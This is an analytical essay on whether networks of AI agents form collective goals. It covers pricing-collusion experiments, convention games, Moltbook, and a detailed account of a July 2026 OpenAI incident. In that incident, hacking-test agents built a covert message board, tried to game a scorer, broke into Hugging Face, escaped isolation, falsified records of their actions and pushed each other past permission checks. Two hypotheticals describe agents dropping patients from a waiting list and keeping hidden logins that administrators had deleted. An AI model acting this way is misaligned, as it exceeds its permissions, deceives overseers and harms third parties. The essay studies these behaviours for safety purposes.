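The punishments matter as evidence because high prices alone don't prove that sellers are cooperating. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programs with no memory of past actions restricted their output, which raises prices, more than programs with a memory did. A program without a memory can't punish a rival for what it did last time, so they had probably just failed to learn the best strategy.

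It is less clear whether real shops behave like this. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices in practice. Newer learning methods may be more practical, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that some of them learned to collude faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs.

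Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of long-run profit earned close to what a monopoly would. Another set of instructions, which noted that a lower price usually brings more sales, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. An update in August 2026 found that the results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

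However, this cooperation is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model. An agent was "patient" if its instructions told it to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
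| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Three agents took longer than two to settle but then charged even higher prices. Five failed to sustain high prices at all. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The results for two identical agents are probably a poor guide to most real markets, which often have many sellers with different software and information. Keppo and colleagues cite one study of a real market, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors used them.

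How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether agents collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a full record of recent prices, including their rival's, and had them choose a price every round. Pairs of these agents could keep prices high. Other agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated their probabilities of choosing each price. Pairs of these agents moved towards competitive prices. Identical copies of a model may therefore collude or compete, depending on what their owners let them see.

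The pricing experiments provide much better evidence than the university or travel-agent examples, because the programs actually coordinated without anyone asking them to. The hardest thing to show is that a pair of sellers has a goal of its own, because each agent's owner gave it the goal of making a profit, and that may be enough to explain what the pair does.

### Tasks that change as agents pass them on

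Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent to reduce waiting times for hip operations. That agent asks a second one to shorten the waiting list. The second asks a third to find people who could come off the list. The third writes to everyone on it and removes anybody who doesn't reply within a week. The list gets shorter and the figures improve, but some of the people removed still need a new hip.

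Each agent replaced its task with something slightly easier to do or measure, and none had to disobey or misunderstand its instructions very badly. Tomašev and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of networks, since agents could break up or reframe a task that was too difficult for any one of them. But small changes add up over a long chain. If each hand-over has a 95% chance of preserving an important condition, such as "don't remove anyone who still needs the operation", the condition has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten hand-overs.

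A chain of misunderstandings usually produces a mess rather than a new goal, so the route is most likely to fail at this step. One agent might shorten the list while another adds patients to it. The network would pursue a goal only if the agents' changes pushed in the same direction and the results affected what the agents did next. That could happen at the hospital if the third agent reported a 30% shorter list, the first agent took this as a success and ordered more of the same, and all three then looked for new ways to remove people. The manager could break the cycle by asking a few of the patients taken off the list whether they had received their operations.

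### Notes that outlast the agents who wrote them

A language model doesn't remember its previous conversations unless its software supplies a record of them, so AI agents often leave notes for later agents. A purpose can survive in these notes after every agent that originally had it is gone.

Imagine a group of agents that maintain an online shop. One of them is making an urgent repair when an administrator resets its password. It finishes the repair and writes in a shared file that it's wise to keep a second login. Later agents read this and routinely create second logins. When the administrators delete those, another agent adds advice on choosing names that look like staff accounts. The repair ended weeks ago, but the agents are now working to keep access that the administrators don't want them to have.

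Fish and colleagues found good evidence that a note can change what a later copy of an agent does, even if neither that copy nor its predecessor wrote the note. Their pricing agents wrote plans and insights for the next round, and the instructions described these files as the work of "a previous copy of yourself". The researchers went back to an early round, erased an agent's insights and replaced its plans with a sentence from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the sentence. But each firm had its own notes, so the experiment doesn't show that a group of agents would follow the same file.

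Agents would also have to trust an old note over conflicting current instructions, which seems to me the least likely step in the shop example.

 

A shared file is easier to inspect than a language model's internal activity, so an administrator who noticed the odd accounts could read the advice and delete it. A group whose agents only obey a note in the file is following a rule, but it has something more like a goal if they rewrite the note whenever the advice stops working.

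### Whether the group would find another way

Sceptics can reply that all five routes lead to outcomes rather than goals. In economics, a market is in equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Two sellers with high prices may be in equilibrium just as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl without trying to get there. Selection can also produce order without a goal, as when waves sort the stones on a beach by size.

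The best test of whether a group has a common goal is to block the way it usually reaches an outcome and see whether it finds another. Watching it recover from a disturbance isn't enough, because a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of a common goal than they first appear, because the sellers returned to high prices after a price cut using a response they had already learned.

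The friends on their way to dinner would pass a proper test for having a goal, since they would take another street if the first was closed. But each of them wants to eat, so the goal isn't one that only the group has. Critch prefers not to call such processes agents, because he thinks the term would cause more confusion than it's worth. The three versions of his production web reach the same end in different ways, but he wrote all three, so they don't show whether a real economy would.

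Experimenters have come close to running the test on Q-learning programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) took programs that had learned to keep prices high with one partner, switched off their learning, and paired them with programs from separate runs. A measure of collusion fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The programs had apparently adapted to a particular partner and couldn't keep prices high without it.

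The results are less clear when the programs can keep learning. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to coordinate with new partners, but only after tens of thousands of further rounds. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), collusion disappeared outside the training environment and didn't come back with more rounds. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) traces the high prices to Q-learning not updating all its estimates at the same time, and proves that programs that update them all together won't collude. This makes the high prices look more like a side effect of how the programs learn than a shared goal.

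Language models are better at finding ways around obstacles to collusion. Bichler and colleagues had them compete against simple programs that kept undercutting their rival's price, which should have driven prices down. The models quickly learned to set a high price for the other program to follow, which kept both prices well above cost. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the market between them. But the undercutting program in Bichler's experiment followed a fixed rule, so only the language model was looking for a way around the obstacle, and it did so for its own firm. Keppo and colleagues also found that their agents didn't get around some obstacles, such as having five sellers in the market.

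A more decisive experiment would separate what is good for the pair from what is good for each seller. Suppose one firm can make its product at a much lower cost than the other. Someone who owned both would steer most customers to the lower-cost firm, even if the other then earned almost nothing. An agent working only for the higher-cost firm would try to keep its customers. If two pricing agents sent customers to the lower-cost firm anyway, and found a new way to do it when the experimenters blocked the first, it would be hard to deny that the pair was pursuing a goal neither owner had set. Until an experiment shows this, the simplest explanation of the high prices is that each agent is trying to make as much money as possible for its own firm.

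## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

In the pricing experiments, each agent acted for a firm. Other experiments have given agents less to compete over, which makes it easier to see what they do in a group that they wouldn't do alone.

A group of AI agents may develop a convention, a capability or a goal during such an experiment. A convention is a habit that each member keeps because the others keep it. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, but once everyone else had switched to the right, no driver had a reason to stay on the left. A capability is something the members can do together, such as lifting a piano. Four people moving a piano have a goal as a group only if they would look for another way upstairs when the staircase turned out to be too narrow.

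### Settling on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models can arrive at a convention without central coordination. They used the naming game, a standard model of how words catch on. In each round, a computer picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent has a record of its own last five rounds but can't see anyone else's. It is instructed to maximise its own points, and the instructions describe a game with one partner, without mentioning a group.

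Early on, most pairs fail to match. But when two agents happen to match on the letter K, each will probably try K again with its next partner, who may then adopt it too. With all four models in the study, one letter eventually replaced the others. Three of the models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached that point by about the 15th round, and groups of 200 agents needed roughly as many rounds as groups of 24.

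Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because nearly every agent picked A to begin with. More surprisingly, groups also favoured certain letters when individual agents had no preference. In 10,000 trials with no history to go on, Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, close to an even split, yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards M.

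The cause is the way the model responds to a mixed record. Suppose an agent has failed to match twice, switching letters in between:

| First round | Second round | How often the agent then chose its last partner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 84.8% (M) |
| Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 45.1% (Q) |

The two records are mirror images, so a model that treated the letters alike would give the same percentage for both. Averaged over the eight most likely records, the chance of choosing M in the third round is 56.3%. After that, agents encounter M more often and match on it more often, and M's lead grows.

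Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups as well as single agents, since someone who checked only a fresh copy of the model would find no bias. The lopsided response was already in the model, and the group produced the records that triggered it. A tester could also have found it by giving a single copy some invented records.

The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by letting a group settle on one letter, then adding agents that always chose the other. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% is enough to convert everyone else. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even without dissenters.

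All of these results are evidence of conventions. Each agent's goal was to score points, and choosing M earned points as long as its partners also chose M. When enough partners stopped choosing M, the agents stopped too.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that even the convention arose spontaneously. Language models were probably trained on research about games like this one, so the agents may have been reproducing a textbook result. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had worked, though fewer could predict that play would converge. They note that people can be influenced in the same way, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome.

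Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the textbook advice would have prevented the result. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every model answered that there was one. Agents that acted on that answer and always kept their first successful letter would have blocked a wider agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. And if agents had been reciting a known outcome, a minority could not have changed it. The reply is stronger on which letter wins than on why pairs coordinate at all, since having read some game theory presumably helps them do that.

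### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which groups of agents usually fail if every agent does the same thing, whereas agreeing on a letter requires it. Each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's numbers and don't know how many players there are. After each round they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

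Suppose the target is 304 and there are ten agents. If they all respond to the feedback in the same way, their total will always be a multiple of ten, so they will swing between 300 and 310 forever. They can hit 304 if four say 31 and six say 30, but that requires them to behave differently from one another without having arranged it.

Riedl tests whether such a group is more than a collection of individuals by measuring what an observer can learn from its members. The method sorts this information into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one member, redundant information is available from any of several members, and synergistic information comes only from looking at members together. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about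 the outcome that matters.

An invented example shows how one version of the measure works. A chain of shops has two ordering agents in each shop. Every day each agent orders one or two crates of milk, and the shop needs three. In half of the shops, the two agents always order different amounts, though it's random which of them orders two. In the other half, they always order the same amount, at random one crate each or two each. Anyone who sees today's total in a shop can tell whether tomorrow's will be three, which is one bit of information, the answer to an even yes-or-no question. Anyone who sees only one agent's order learns nothing about tomorrow. The score is the information from the total minus the information from each member alone:

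1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit

Now replace each pair with two clones that both order one crate on one day and two on the next, with half of the shops a day behind the others. Today's total still gives away tomorrow's, but so does either agent's order by itself:

1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit

The clones coordinate perfectly, but their information is entirely redundant.

A positive score shows that a group has structure, but the group may not have a goal such as supplying its shop. If the shop started to need four crates, two agents that always ordered different amounts would still score one bit, even though they would leave the shop one crate short every day.

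Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A third of the groups had plain instructions. In another third, each agent also had a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the rest, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

The typical score was above zero in all three conditions, after corrections for chance patterns and trends over time. This evidence comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual significance test individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected to pass by chance. The experiment therefore supports a claim about such groups in general, but it could rarely identify a particular group as a collective.

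The current guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict how far off the next total would be only in groups whose agents were told to think about the others. Even in those groups, the three agents' guesses predicted no more than those of the best pair among them. Riedl's explanation is that agents who can't see one another all adjust to the same feedback and don't form ties with particular partners.

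Groups in the three conditions hit the target about equally often, so more structure did not bring more success. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This fits the everyday idea that a team needs a common aim as well as a division of labour, though Riedl cautions that the two measures are hard to separate from performance. He used only one task, and one of his main measures could detect synergy only between pairs.

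At most, the groups had the ability to coordinate. Their goal of reaching the target came from the instructions, and a sentence in the prompt was enough to change how they coordinated. Riedl adds that synergy also arises among very simple programs and is not a sign of sophisticated thought.

### How groups lose hold of a task

The same experiments produced many failures. In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 are about 37% of those for a group of three (0.92¹²). Setting the model to answer more randomly improved the odds, presumably because it made the identical agents behave less alike.

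Weaker and stronger models failed in different ways. Groups built on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model Riedl tried, mostly kept swinging above and below the target. Groups built on Qwen3, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before it answers, succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 groups. But some Qwen3 agents never arrived at a number because they kept trying to reconcile a sensible strategy for one player with feedback that depended on everyone. A greater ability to reason about other agents can therefore also cause failures.

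A group that fails to keep to a target it was given is unlikely to keep pursuing one that nobody gave it. But Riedl's agents couldn't talk to each other, and if they could, one might have proposed who should say 31 and who should say 30. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about groups that exchange messages, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026. Riedl's models are also much less advanced than today's.

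### Agents with nothing to do

People gave the guessing groups a target, but the 25 agents in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* had none, and they covered their shared canvas with separate drawings. Olivier Auber ran the experiment, and his explanation is that a language model can describe a jumble at any length, so it has no need to simplify. A person can't keep 25 elaborate drawings in mind and so looks for something simple to join in with. In a session with kindergarten children, one child drew a small house and the others copied it within minutes.

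In an experiment by Auber, nine agents drew on a shared canvas and had to describe the emerging picture within a word limit. An agent that could not do so had to copy a neighbour. The boundaries between the drawings began to disappear, and simple shapes spread across the canvas.

In the next phase, he replaced the word limit with a score for the whole canvas. A separate agent estimated how complex the picture was to produce and subtracted how complex it was to describe, so an intricate picture of something recognisable scored highly. The drawing agents saw this score and tried to raise it. They started completing one another's shapes, turning an eye into a face and an oval next to something like a cat into a bowl, so that the scene could pass for a cat drinking milk.

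Finally, Auber had the agents predict how the canvas would develop, ranked them by accuracy and showed everyone the ranking. Agents copied the best predictors. This made the best predictors' patterns easier to predict, which kept those agents at the top. When a new shape took hold elsewhere on the canvas, other agents replaced them at the top.

No one told the agents to draw a cat, so this is the closest that any of these experiments came to a group goal that nobody designed. But the agents had instructions to make the canvas score well, and a cat scores well. An experimenter could have learned more about whether the cat was a goal by painting over its head. If the agents had kept redrawing the head even when a different picture would have scored just as highly, the group would have seemed to be pursuing the cat itself, whereas turning what was left into something else would have meant that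 the cat was only a way to score.

Auber calls the sessions preliminary. They lasted about an hour each, and he didn't control for an agent's position on the canvas, which could affect who led. The public ranking may also have produced the hierarchy it was meant to measure, although some agents attracted more imitators than others before there was a ranking.

### Moltbook

The largest group of AI agents studied so far formed outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. It was for AI agents only, with people "welcome to observe". Moltbook later claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Within days of the opening, agents were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism,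 and publishing manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Much of this turned out to involve people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million supposed agents, and that the news site 404 Media found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

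Li tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. Most agents used software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.30. Li took a result below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and one above 1.0 as a sign of a person's involvement.

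Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had made headlines to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed a suggestion built into the platform, and the origin of the sixth was unclear. Four closely coordinated accounts had written 32% of all comments.

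A security breach gave Li a way to check the method. The site closed for about 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents in again when it reopened. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which makes sense if hands-on owners noticed the reopening first. But promotional language and other possible traces of human prompting were no more common among the irregular accounts. Timing also shows only whether a person triggered a post, so an agent that preaches exactly every four hours may still be doing so because its owner told it to start a religion. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) takes the more cautious view that public posts alone can't establish how much of the content came from people.

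The posts seem to have had little effect on what agents posted next, whoever wrote them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared posts using software that represents the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists. They took an agent's posts ten at a time, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked which group the agent's next ten posts resembled more. The new posts moved no closer to the popular ones than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Agents' posts also didn't become more like the posts they had commented on.

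The network connected millions of agents that could each adapt, but they had not become much of a society. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, so the network had no lasting leaders. When the researchers asked on the forum who its influential users were, the agents couldn't agree and often made up their references. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that short chains of contacts linked the agents, as they do on human networks, but suggests that the exchanges may have imitated human ones only superficially. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares the site to a place where many agents broadcast and few interact.

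*MoltNet* (2026) examines the behavior of 148,000 agents over a month. Agents posted more after receiving many votes, and their posts drifted away from their stated personas. Communities developed their own norms, and members objected when others broke them. Hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, though agents usually dropped out of a quarrel before it got worse.

These findings can be reconciled. An agent can write more after a success without changing its subject, and it can answer rudely in a rude thread because it is responding to that thread, without being rude elsewhere. People could also have caused some of the effects, since an owner whose agent gets a lot of votes has a reason to make it post again. If the agents did develop the norms themselves, the norms are conventions, like the letters in the naming game.

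None of these studies found a goal that belonged to Moltbook as a whole. That is weak evidence against such goals elsewhere, because nothing on the forum depended on agents working together. Li and colleagues also treated every account as an autonomous agent, and their measure of average meaning could miss agents passing each other something short and specific, such as a password or a useful trick.

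### Copies that agree without influencing each other

Agents that run on the same model may do the same thing without having influenced one another. They may simply be responding alike to the same situation, as people all over a city put up umbrellas when it rains. The groups that always settled on A in the naming game are a clear example, since most of their agents would have chosen A even if they had never met another agent.

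Cutting the connections between agents should help if they are leading one another into bad behavior. But if each copy would have behaved the same way alone, disconnecting them will change very little, and the problem will recur wherever someone runs the model.

Each group in the naming game consisted of copies of one model, but each agent's first choice, made before it had heard from any other, serves as a check. Llama 3.1 agents split evenly between M and Q at first and agreed later, so contact must have made the difference. Riedl compared his groups with scrambled versions of their own data, shifting each agent's guesses in time so that its behaviour stayed the same but no longer lined up with the others'. This removes accidental similarity, but is less good at removing a shared response to the same feedback, which was his own explanation for much of the coordination. In Auber's experiment,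 the agents that drew, described and predicted the canvas all ran on one model, so an agent might have been easy to predict only because the predictor was its copy. Auber suggests using a different model family as the judge.

A fuller test would run the same task in three versions. In the first, the agents work alone and receive no messages. In the second, they are connected as usual. In the third, each agent receives messages recorded in an earlier run with other agents, so nobody is responding to it. Suppose researchers count the agents that start collecting passwords they don't need. If 70% do so alone and 72% do so when connected, the copies are behaving alike without needing to communicate. If the figures are 5% and 72%, the messages are responsible. Comparing the second and third versions would then show whether the agents have to respond to each other or whether reading about passwords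 is enough.

The researchers could also plant a different suggestion in each of several groups at the start. If the agents influence one another, the groups should end up behaving differently depending on the suggestion, whereas copies that merely think alike should end up behaving the same way regardless. Mixing models from several companies would be a further check, though an imperfect one, because those models have learned from much of the same text. If the agents collected passwords even when they were alone, researchers would need to look for the cause in the model's training, and the network would only have made the behavior easier to notice.

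## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it meant each agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 agents contacted each other between 8 and 13 July through a message board they had set up themselves, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also escaped from their isolated computers, broke into other companies' systems and falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

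Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR and Redwood are independent organisations that study risks from AI. The researchers and OpenAI published separate accounts on 26 August.

### A request for help

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof of success. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. Some of the exercises are unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22%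 of the test but 93% of the exercises that came up on the board, which suggests that agents mostly turned to one another when they were stuck.

Tens of thousands of agents were running, and they all installed software from the same internal service. On 8 July one of them, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, decided that its exercise was impossible. It had noticed that it could leave text on the service where other agents might see it, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that it had started the messaging. According to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, it thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment and that they were a collective.

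OpenAI's technical report traces an earlier board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. In early July, engineers dealing with a security problem rebuilt the service, which erased the board, although the leaders of the response weren't aware of it. Within days, agents had made a new one by a different method.

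PHASEONE10841 belonged to a new test run and was looking for help with its own exercise. It didn't know about a smaller board that other agents had started five hours earlier. The episode looks like a group getting round an obstacle, which would be evidence that the group had a goal, and Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, interpreted it that way in *AI*, a post on his blog baronca. A simpler explanation is that the model had a habit and repeated it in each new situation. The model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. The company believes the habit began with exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

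### Days of work to satisfy an imaginary check

Within about four hours of the first message, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject any flag the agent had got in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never installed such a check. The agents spent the following days trying to satisfy the check they expected, and OpenAI says this effort did not improve their scores.

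Agents that had seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their records and fail them. One of these agents arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could run much longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it notes so that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer became an important coordinator and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, most of which were aimed at getting the scorer to accept an answer to an impossible exercise.

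The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents thought the company might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details, and early the next morning it found a way in. Before that discovery, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

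The agents' aims had changed a great deal in three days. They first tried to solve an exercise, then to get its flag, then to make the scorer accept the flag, then to learn how the scorer worked, and finally to break into a company that might have that information. Each aim served the one before it, as removing people from a waiting list served the aim of shortening the list in the hospital example. OpenAI quotes one agent as reasoning that its task had been an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

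The group used the board as its memory, and its members adapted quickly. But it got no feedback on the outcome it cared about most, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. The agents knew this was a problem and tried to solve it, but by 13 July they still hadn't learned that the check didn't exist.

### How the agents divided the work

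The coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July but fell to about 5% by 11 July. Agents often passed on parts of what it gave them. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. This made the coordinator influential, but other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

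By a rough count based on their wording, about 37,400 messages on the board shared information or ideas, and about 19,300 asked questions or made requests. Only about 3,800 assigned tasks, announced plans or told others to stop.

But the agents did develop rules. An agent could "own" a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, an important file disappeared while its owner, agent B, wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to use it, because the team had agreed that only B would make changes. D looked up how long another member had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, put its copy in place. When B returned, it thanked D.

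Other attempts at coordination went badly. An agent that wanted approval for a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off something nobody wanted, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who wrote a message. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

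Some of these habits spread in the same way as letters in the naming game. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and began exchanging messages this way with agents working on the same exercise. Others saw mailboxes in use and copied them. These habits are impressive, but they are only conventions.

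### Agents that gave up their own chances

Most surprisingly, some agents risked failing their own exercises to help others. One project needed agents to leave an automatic alarm running when they submitted their answers, so that it would send the board information about the scorer. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it couldn't benefit, and a malfunction might make it fail its exercise. Other experiments could crash the agent that tried them. One volunteer said it would report back but never did, and others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

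The coordinator had some agents act as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into taking part. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run a risky experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, since it was already poisoned, and that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise. The investigators couldn't confirm whether it ran the experiment.

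These sacrifices cost less than they seem to, at least by the agents' own reckoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.02 expected passes, while the others would gain 300 × 0.01 = 3. If w is how much it values another agent's pass compared with its own, the experiment is worthwhile when

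3w > 0.02, or w > 0.007

So it only needs to care about another agent's success roughly 1% as much as its own. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would need to care 20% as much. Most of the volunteers in the investigators' examples were poisoned or nearly out of budget. One poisoned agent had a very large budget left and needed more persuading, but it eventually concluded that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

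The agent that invented the alarm, however, deleted it minutes before submitting. It had prepared an ambitious version, but estimated that the risk to its own exercise was greater than the likely benefit. An agent whose only goal was to help the group would probably have left the alarm running.

Agents were also generous when it required little sacrifice. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. In rare cases, agents made explicit trades, each offering the other the same kind of help.

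### Doubts and refusals

The agents generally understood that nobody had authorised the attack. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 of the records and found none in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its exercise. One agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server". Another asked itself whether the attack was ethical.

Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent did refuse to take part, after recognising that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads. Another had gained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using its stolen access. A third reasoned that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

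The group sometimes held its members back. An agent that could have emailed the owner of a private dataset worried that this would amount to manipulating a real person, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first one complied. The investigators think the agent that vetoed it had probably taken part in the attack itself. But in a case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another pressed it to continue by posting the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

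A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few treated the board as the proper authority. One that found an exposed private key posted an urgent call for containment there. If the agents had been using the board only as a store of useful tips, they would have had no reason to ask it for permission or report problems to it.

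### How far the records can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long, and could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the records, classify behaviour and write summaries. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, a reviewing agent described a plain deception without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second reviewer partly excused it because other agents on the board had approved it.

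GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up roughly 5% of the agents involved. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the reviewing agents lied, and warn that their summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. That matters here because exaggerated coordination would make the group seem more like a single agent than it was.

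OpenAI and the investigators chose the scope of the questions together, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the investigators' report. OpenAI didn't pay them, but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's explanation of why the agents were willing to collaborate has not been independently confirmed. The agents' written reasoning may also not reflect what caused their behaviour.

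The records also cover only agents that found the board. Learning what the board changed would require comparing them with agents that had equally impossible exercises and never found it. Some evidence suggests that the behaviour came from habits the copies already had. Agents usually noticed one another because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and on 13 May an agent in a training run, acting on its own reasoning, used a leaked Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. But it is hard to explain how quickly agents joined the July attack without the board. They might have joined because others persuaded them or simply because they learned from the board that there was now a way in.

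### Whether the goal belonged to the group

The individual agents had goals by the usual criteria, since they kept looking for new ways to pass when the old ones failed. It's also fairly clear that many of them picked up a goal nobody had assigned, since no one had told them to help strangers cheat on exercises different from their own. It remains unclear whether the agents only shared this goal or the group itself had it.

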